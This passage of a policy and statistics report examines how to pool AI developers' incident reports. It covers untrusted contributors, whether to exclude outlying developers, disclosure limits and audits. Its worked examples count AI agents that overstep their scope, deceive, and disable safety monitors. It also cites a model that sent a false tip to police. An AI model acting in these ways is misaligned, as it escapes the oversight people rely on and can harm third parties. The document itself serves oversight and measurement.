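Laboratories in a key comparison are all trying to measure one true value, so a difference between their results means at least one is wrong. AI developers have different agents and customers, so much of τ may reflect real differences, which limits the comparison. Possolo and colleagues note that if all the laboratories tend to be too low, no procedure that uses only their results can detect it. The same is true if every developer misses most of its incidents.

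### A limit that more contributors cannot remove

A larger pool would improve the estimate of τ, but it would not remove the effect of contributors that send false data. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much error must remain. In their setting, many contributors each send a batch of *n* records, and each record falls into one of several categories. A fraction ε of the contributors may send anything, including misleading data they design after seeing everyone else's. The honest contributors' true category shares may differ from the target shares by a distance of up to η, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between shares.

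Qiao and Valiant proved that no method can guarantee, with a probability above one half, an error smaller than

2η + ε/√(2*n*),

even with infinitely many contributors. The result holds for ε below one half and η below one quarter.

The second term arises because dishonest contributors can hide a small shift. If two sets of category shares differ by a small amount α, batches of *n* records drawn from them differ by roughly α√*n*. If a share ε of contributors is dishonest, they can hide a difference of about ε between batches, and so a shift α of about ε/√*n*. More records per contributor make the shift harder to hide, but more contributors do not help if the same share of them is dishonest.

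Suppose one developer in eight is dishonest and each developer sends 100 incident reports, sorted into overreach and deception. The second term is 0.125/√200, or about 0.009, which is less than half a percentage point on each share. If the honest developers' shares differ from the target by up to 0.05, the first term adds 0.10, more than ten times as much. Differences among honest developers are therefore probably a bigger obstacle to pooling AI incident reports than a single dishonest developer.

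The formula gives the worst-case error, not the likely error in a real pool. It is of little use for very rare events, for which the worst case is far too pessimistic.

Methods that come close to the limit need many contributors. Qiao and Valiant's guarantee assumes that fewer than one in 900 contributors is dishonest, though they say the proof could allow slightly more. The running time of their general method also grows exponentially with the number of categories, and later researchers looked for faster methods. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), one later estimator needs on the order of k/ε² batches, where k is the number of categories and ε is the fraction of contributors who are dishonest. With two categories and one dishonest developer in eight, that is 128 developers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

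If half or more of the contributors are dishonest, an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which contributors to believe. Qiao and Valiant mention that having a small amount of verified data as well might solve this problem. For incident reports, that data could come from an audit of a few developers' logs.

### Why a typical rate cannot show whether a rare failure exists

All of these methods are designed to prevent a few contributors from determining the pooled result. That helps when estimating a typical overreach rate, but it hides a failure that only one developer has reported. For disabled monitors, the median, the trimmed mean and the Winsorised mean are all zero. The median would still be zero if three of the eight developers reported disabled monitors, no matter how many they reported.

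The random-effects model on log rates cannot use zero counts unless the analyst adjusts them, commonly by adding half a report to every count. For this column, this adjustment gives a τ of zero and a pooled rate of 1.3 per million, more than three times the plain pooled rate of 0.375. H's adjusted count of 3.5 gets half the total weight because the other developers' adjusted counts of 0.5 have very large chance variances.

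Count models, such as Poisson regression, can handle zeros without this correction. If all eight developers share one rate, such a model estimates it at 0.375 per million. That is a reasonable average, but no average can show whether H's three reports are genuine.

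## Deciding on an exclusion and publishing the result

Only an investigation can establish whether H's reports are genuine, and the analyst should decide beforehand what each possible answer would mean for the pool. Medical researchers, hospital auditors and statistical agencies have all faced similar decisions. Their practice suggests this order of work:

1. State the aim, such as estimating a typical rate, comparing developers or finding new kinds of failure.
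2. Before seeing the results, write down the measures, the thresholds for a flag and the reasons that would justify changing or removing data.
3. Check the flagged records with the developer.
4. Look for independent evidence of the cause.
5. Choose between correcting the data, reporting them separately, reducing their weight and removing them.
6. Publish the result with and without the developer.
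7. Keep any removed reports so that reviewers can still examine individual events.

### Rules to write before seeing the results

The analyst considers the aim first because it is sometimes enough to decide whether to exclude H. Of the three aims, only estimating a typical rate gives the analyst a reason to limit H's influence.

The Cochrane Handbook is a standard guide to reviewing medical research. Its chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) calls it generally "unwise" to exclude studies because of their results, since this may bias the answer. Reviewers can remove a study with more confidence if its odd result has an obvious explanation. Even this test is unreliable, because almost every study differs from the others in some way.

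Suppose an analyst checks developers for 20 traits, such as using a particular testing company or replacing a monitor in the spring, and each developer has a one in eight chance of having each trait. The chance that at least one trait belongs to developer H alone is about 63%. The analyst would then have a plausible reason for removing H that may have nothing to do with its overreach count.

For the fictional pool, the analyst could write down four reasons for changing or removing a report: it repeats another report, it describes an event outside the agreed definition, it was a false alarm, or nobody can verify it. A developer's high count would not be a reason. The analyst should also apply each check to every developer, because searching only H's reports for duplicates can lower only H's count.

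The analyst uses the flagging rule only to choose whose records to check first, so the rule can be simple, such as flagging any contributor whose robust z-score on overreach or deception is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

Deeks and colleagues also point out that reviewers need not calculate an average, since it can be misleading when results vary considerably. If confidentiality allows the eight overreach rates to be published, a regulator would learn more from them than from the single figure of 178 per million.

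### Checking the records with the developer

National clinical audits in England and Wales compare hospitals on measures such as death rates. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which commissions the audits, tells them how to handle extreme results. Under HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), a result more than two standard deviations from the expected one is normally an "alert", and a result more than three away is an "alarm". An alarm starts a fixed sequence:

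| Stage | Who acts | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data handling and the analysis | Audit team | 10 |
| Tell the hospital's lead clinician and share the data | Audit team | 5 |
| Reply in writing, with any errors or explanations | Hospital | 25 |
| Review the reply and repeat the analysis if the data were wrong | Audit team | 20 |
| Notify the hospital's chief executive and the authorities | Audit team | 5 |
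| Publish the result with the hospital's name | Audit team | On the report's normal date |

The stages before publication add up to 65 working days, or 13 weeks. A pool that reports once a year could probably manage a similar timetable.

The sequence protects a hospital from a mistaken flag, but if the data were right, the audit publishes the extreme result along with any response from the hospital. It does not wait for the hospital to finish its own investigation, and if the hospital does not respond, the audit publishes that too. HQIP's *What are outliers?* describes a flag as "a starting point for investigation rather than a definitive judgement".

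Under HQIP's guidance, an audit that analyses outliers for the first time may leave out the hospitals' names while it tests the process, but in later years it should name those with alarms. The same concession could suit a new AI pool.

H's overreach count could go through a sequence like this, but its three disabled-monitor reports are too few, because HQIP requires measures to use events that are frequent enough for a meaningful statistical test. Thirteen weeks is also too long to wait before examining urgent information. NATCAN (2026), which runs national cancer audits, has a separate escalation route for information that suggests a serious risk of harm to patients. An AI pool needs a similar route so that someone examines a report of a disabled monitor when it arrives.

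The audits have advantages that AI pools mostly lack. They compare many hospitals, adjust for differences between patients, and can refer a hospital in England to its regulator, the Care Quality Commission.

### What blood tests added to the TOPCAT trial

Checking H's records with H can reveal errors, but H has a stake in what the check finds. TOPCAT, a large heart-failure trial, shows that independent evidence is valuable but can still leave a lot to argue about.

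TOPCAT tested the drug spironolactone in patients who had heart failure even though their hearts pumped out a near-normal share of their blood with each beat. According to ACC's *Geographic Disparities* (2016), the trial enrolled 3,445 patients at 233 sites in six countries. It counted cardiovascular deaths, aborted cardiac arrests and hospital stays for heart failure. *The non-steroidal mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist finerenone and heart failure* reports that one of these happened to 18.6% of patients on the drug and 20.4% of those on placebo.

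A hazard ratio below 1 favours the drug:

| Region | Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,445 | 0.89 | 0.77 to 1.04 |
| The Americas | 1,767 | 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.98 |
| Russia and Georgia | 1,678 | 1.10 | 0.79 to 1.51 |

The overall result was not statistically significant, but the result for the Americas was. Pfeffer (2015) also reports that the event rate on placebo was roughly four times as high in the Americas as in Russia and Georgia, so the patients in the two regions differed regardless of the drug's effect.

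Marc Pfeffer, one of the trial's investigators, presented the case for setting those patients aside. According to MDedge's *TOPCAT reconsidered*, he argued that many of them probably either did not have this kind of heart failure or did not take the drug. At that stage the argument relied heavily on the low event rates themselves, and Deeks and colleagues warn against that kind of reasoning.

Blood tests later provided separate evidence. De Denus, O'Meara and colleagues (2017), in *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, tested stored samples for canrenone, a substance the body makes from spironolactone. Modest (2017) reports that 206 patients from the United States and Canada and 160 from Russia had samples. A year into the trial, 76 of the 101 North American patients assigned to the drug (75%) and 66 of the 70 Russian patients assigned to it (94%) said they were taking it. Among the patients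 who said they were taking it, the laboratory found no canrenone in 30% of the Russians, compared with 3% of the North Americans.

Patients at the Russian sites reported taking the drug more consistently than the North American patients did. But canrenone levels rose with the reported dose only in the North American patients, according to MDedge's *More TOPCAT flaws back spironolactone's HFpEF efficacy*. These tests are strong evidence because they measured whether patients took the drug, not how well the patients did.

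There are still good arguments against dropping the two countries:

- Nobody had planned the exclusion, and it changes the conclusion from "no significant benefit" to "significant benefit". If the drug worked equally well in both regions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time.
- Event rates differ between regions in other trials too. *International geographic variation in event rates* found higher rates in the United States and Canada than in Eastern Europe and Russia in two earlier trials, by factors of 1.34 and 1.85 after adjustment. Differences in diagnosis, patients' risk or the threshold for admission to hospital could explain this. The factors are well below four, though, so ordinary regional variation probably isn't the whole story.
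- The tests covered a small sample of Russian patients and none from Georgia.
- Missed doses alone would not produce a hazard ratio of 1.10. If 30% of the Russian and Georgian patients took nothing and the rest benefited as much as those in the Americas, the ratio would be roughly 0.87. That is inside the region's wide interval, so chance could account for the rest.

The two countries also affected the overall result less than their 49% share of the patients suggests. They had so few events that they supplied only about a quarter of the statistical information, judging by the widths of the confidence intervals.

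Specialists have not settled the question. The cardiologist Barry Greenberg told MDedge that the blood tests made him even more ready to exclude the two countries, but that any recommendation of the drug should be "somewhat guarded". US guidelines endorsed the drug weakly. A later study, *Weight Change and Mortality Risk in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, left out all 1,678 patients from Russia and Georgia. The 2026 review *Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Heart Failure* says the drug's role remained uncertain after TOPCAT.

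The fairest presentation is probably the three rows of the table together with the blood results. The investigators could report those results in 2017, three years after publishing the trial, only because they had kept the samples. Developers' logs could allow similar later checks on AI incidents. GovAI recommends that reporting schemes specify which data developers must preserve, and according to Hoefer, the federal practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs.

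### Two possible findings about H

Suppose the check on H's records finds that H's software entered some events several times, and that 480 of its 600 overreach reports are duplicates. The analyst corrects H's count to 120 and keeps H in the pool, which gives 945 reports in eight million runs, or 118 per million.

Removing H would also give 118 per million, but it would delete H's 210 deception reports and three disabled-monitor reports, so correction is clearly better. The disabled-monitor reports need the same check. If all three describe one event, the count falls to one, but the pool still contains evidence that an agent can disable a monitor.

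A sample can reveal duplicate reports but is a poor basis for correcting the count. If a reviewer checked 100 of the 600 reports and found 80 duplicates, the number of distinct events among all 600 could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 170. The analyst should check all 600 before publishing a corrected count.

Suppose instead that H's reports are sound, and that tests with planted incidents confirm the detection shares assumed earlier, 80% for H and 16% for the others. The estimated true rates are then 750 incidents per million runs for H and 737 for the others, so H's agents have incidents about as often as the others' do.

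| | 480 duplicates | Better monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| H's overreach count after the check | 120 | 600 |
| Action | Correct the count and keep H | Keep H and adjust every developer for detection |
| Reported rate for the pool | 118 per million | 178 per million |
| Estimated true rate | Unknown without detection tests | About 740 per million |
| Effect of removing H instead | Same overreach rate, but H's other reports disappear | A rate of 118, less than a sixth of the estimated true rate |

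Adjusted rates are much less precise than raw counts. If a developer filed 120 reports and caught eight of 50 planted incidents, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%, and its reports could correspond to about 420 to 1,440 events. The analyst should publish the reported rate beside the adjusted one and say how many planted incidents each estimate depends on.

Reducing H's weight is not a good response to either finding. The heavy-tailed model gives H less than 1% of the total weight, which would be a serious mistake if H were the only developer that measured overreach well. Down-weighting makes more sense when nobody can find the cause and the aim is to estimate a typical rate. Reporting a developer's results separately is better when it uses a different definition and its reports lack the detail needed to reclassify them.

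The analyst should remove a figure only when nobody can correct or verify it, and can usually keep the rest of the developer's data. The analyst should archive any removed reports with the reason for and date of removal, so a reviewer can return to them if another developer reports something similar.

### Publishing when one developer dominates

A published result should show how much it depends on the decision about exclusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, includes a sensitivity analysis with bands that show how a ratio of AI incidents to usage changes when the calculation leaves out one or two components. For H, the analyst would give the rates with and without H's reports, the reason for any change, the evidence, the name of whoever decided, and H's reply.

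This is harder because H supplied 600 of the 1,425 overreach reports, or 42%. US antitrust guidance on health care, which other industries also used, set a ceiling of 25% on each contributor's share of a statistic until the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidance in 2023. The agencies had said they would not normally challenge a survey of competitors that met this limit if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five contributors supplied data for each statistic.

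Exceeding the ceiling did not make an exchange illegal, but it removed the assurance. The overreach total would have failed this test with H included. Without H, the largest share would be D's 17%. METR's pool would have failed because it had only four contributors. Incident counts are less useful than prices to companies that want to collude, so the old ceiling is at most a rough guide for AI pools.

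Statistical agencies worry about a different problem, which is that one company can estimate another's figure by subtracting its own from a published total. Under the p-percent rule, an agency publishes a total only if

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution ≥ (*p*/100) × largest contribution.

The left-hand side is the error the second-largest contributor would make if it subtracted its own figure from the total and assumed the rest came from the largest. With *p* set at 10, the overreach total passes easily, because 1,425 − 600 − 140 = 685 and the rule requires only 60. D would subtract its own 140 and get 1,285, more than twice H's real count of 600.

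The disabled-monitor total fails because all three reports came from H, so 3 − 3 − 0 = 0, which is below the required 0.3. The agency would have to suppress this total and make sure readers couldn't calculate it from the rest of the table. If the report gave 3,208 incidents of all kinds, 1,425 of overreach and 1,780 of deception, any reader could subtract to find the missing three.

Publishing the overreach total with and without H also defeats the protection, because subtracting one from the other gives H's count (1,425 − 825 = 600). Publishing rounded rates instead hardly helps, since 178 per million over eight million runs and 118 per million over seven million imply that the excluded developer had about 598 reports. Even if the report doesn't name H, H's competitors could probably guess which developer it is.

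The simplest solution is for H to agree to the disclosure. Otherwise, the analyst could publish the total with the median rate of 125 per million. Readers could tell from the gap between the median and the average of 178 that the distribution is uneven, without learning H's count. A regulator could still see the full calculation in confidence.

A description of how a monitor was disabled matters more than a count of such incidents. The report could describe how at least one developer's agent disabled a monitor, without details that identify H. It should also note that the count is withheld, since readers might otherwise take a blank entry for zero. The other seven developers need enough technical detail to search their own logs, and they may have to receive it privately.

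### How exclusion affects candour

If the pool removes H because of its high count, nobody uses the reports from the good monitoring H paid for. A developer whose agents really are worse might welcome removal, because its worst figures would disappear from the published rate. But if the pool keeps H and ranks developers by raw counts, customers and regulators may penalise H for finding what its competitors miss.

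Developers already have reasons to be cautious about sharing reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warned in a May 2026 issue brief that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, any of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

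He also describes a 2026 case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police learned of it in early October and criticised the delay of roughly two months. The criticism may well be fair, but a company that never looked for such incidents would not have received it.

Publishing detection results beside the counts would remove some of this unfairness. A reader who knew what share of planted incidents each developer caught would interpret counts of 600 and 120 reports differently. The competitor would also have a reason to improve its monitoring.

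A pool must also deal with developers that send nothing. HQIP treats non-participation by an eligible hospital as an alarm, and the audit publishes the hospital's name in a list of non-participants. A hospital that submits data for only some measures gets an alarm for each missing one. Withholding data is therefore no safer than reporting a bad result. This works because the eligible hospitals are known and public authorities back the audits, whereas a voluntary AI pool has neither a complete list of members nor any power over them.

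### METR's silent exits

METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently and avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR says its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, which influenced both the exit option and its fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

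These are reasonable grounds for a first attempt. The companies gave METR more access to confidential information, and more editorial freedom, than in earlier evaluations. Stricter terms might have left METR with fewer participants or none. METR still stands by its conclusions.

Silent exit still lets the contributor decide on its own exclusion, with no published reason. If H left the fictional pool this way, the published figures would be the same as if the analyst had removed H, but readers would not know that an eighth developer had taken part.

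The bias depends on which developers withdraw. If one developer in five has a serious problem, and half of those withdraw while everyone else stays, the share with a serious problem falls from 20% to 11% (0.10/0.90). These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but readers can't rule it out because companies had the option to withdraw.

The pool could publish how many developers started and how many finished, without naming those that left. There are so few frontier developers that people might still guess which ones left, so participants would need to accept this rule before joining.

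### Safe harbours and independent investigation

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests independent auditors could help detect.

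That combination is better than protection alone. A safe harbour that covered the incident itself could shield a careless developer from the people it harmed, so it would be wiser to protect only the act of reporting promptly and completely. Even a well-designed safe harbour would not stop customers from avoiding a company with a high incident count, or help a developer find incidents that its monitors miss. There seems to be no direct evidence yet of how much it would change AI developers' behaviour, so it would be better to start with a pilot.

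Anonymous reporting offers wider protection but makes the data harder to check. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Without knowing who sent the three disabled-monitor reports, an analyst could not tell whether they came from one developer or three, or check them for duplicates. An independent body could avoid this problem by giving each developer a code and keeping the key.

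GovAI would make reporting near misses mandatory, while the Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better suited to them and fears that broad mandatory rules would discourage sharing and bury important signals. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in the outcome. The worry about volume is still reasonable, as Amazon's million retracted reports suggest. But voluntary reports are a weak basis for estimating rates.

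Independent investigations depend less on a developer's candour. GovAI wants such investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It says voluntary investigations, including those of the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. An investigator with access to H's logs could establish whether its three reports describe separate events, and whether the agents disabled the monitors deliberately or accidentally.

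Support for better channels appears to be fairly broad. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements in AI security with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and ran the test environments behind several of the 2026 intrusions. They disclose that they could benefit from some of the recommendations.

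Random audits could find a developer that reports too little, which an investigation that starts with a report cannot do. Suppose auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen runs at a developer that reports 120 cases of overreach per million, and recognise every case they see. They should find about 1.2 cases if the developer reports everything, but 7.5 if the true rate is 750 per million. A rule that treats four or more cases as a sign of under-reporting would wrongly flag an honest developer about 3% of the time and catch the under-reporter about 94% of the time. For failures as rare as disabled monitors, auditors would have to search millions of runs.
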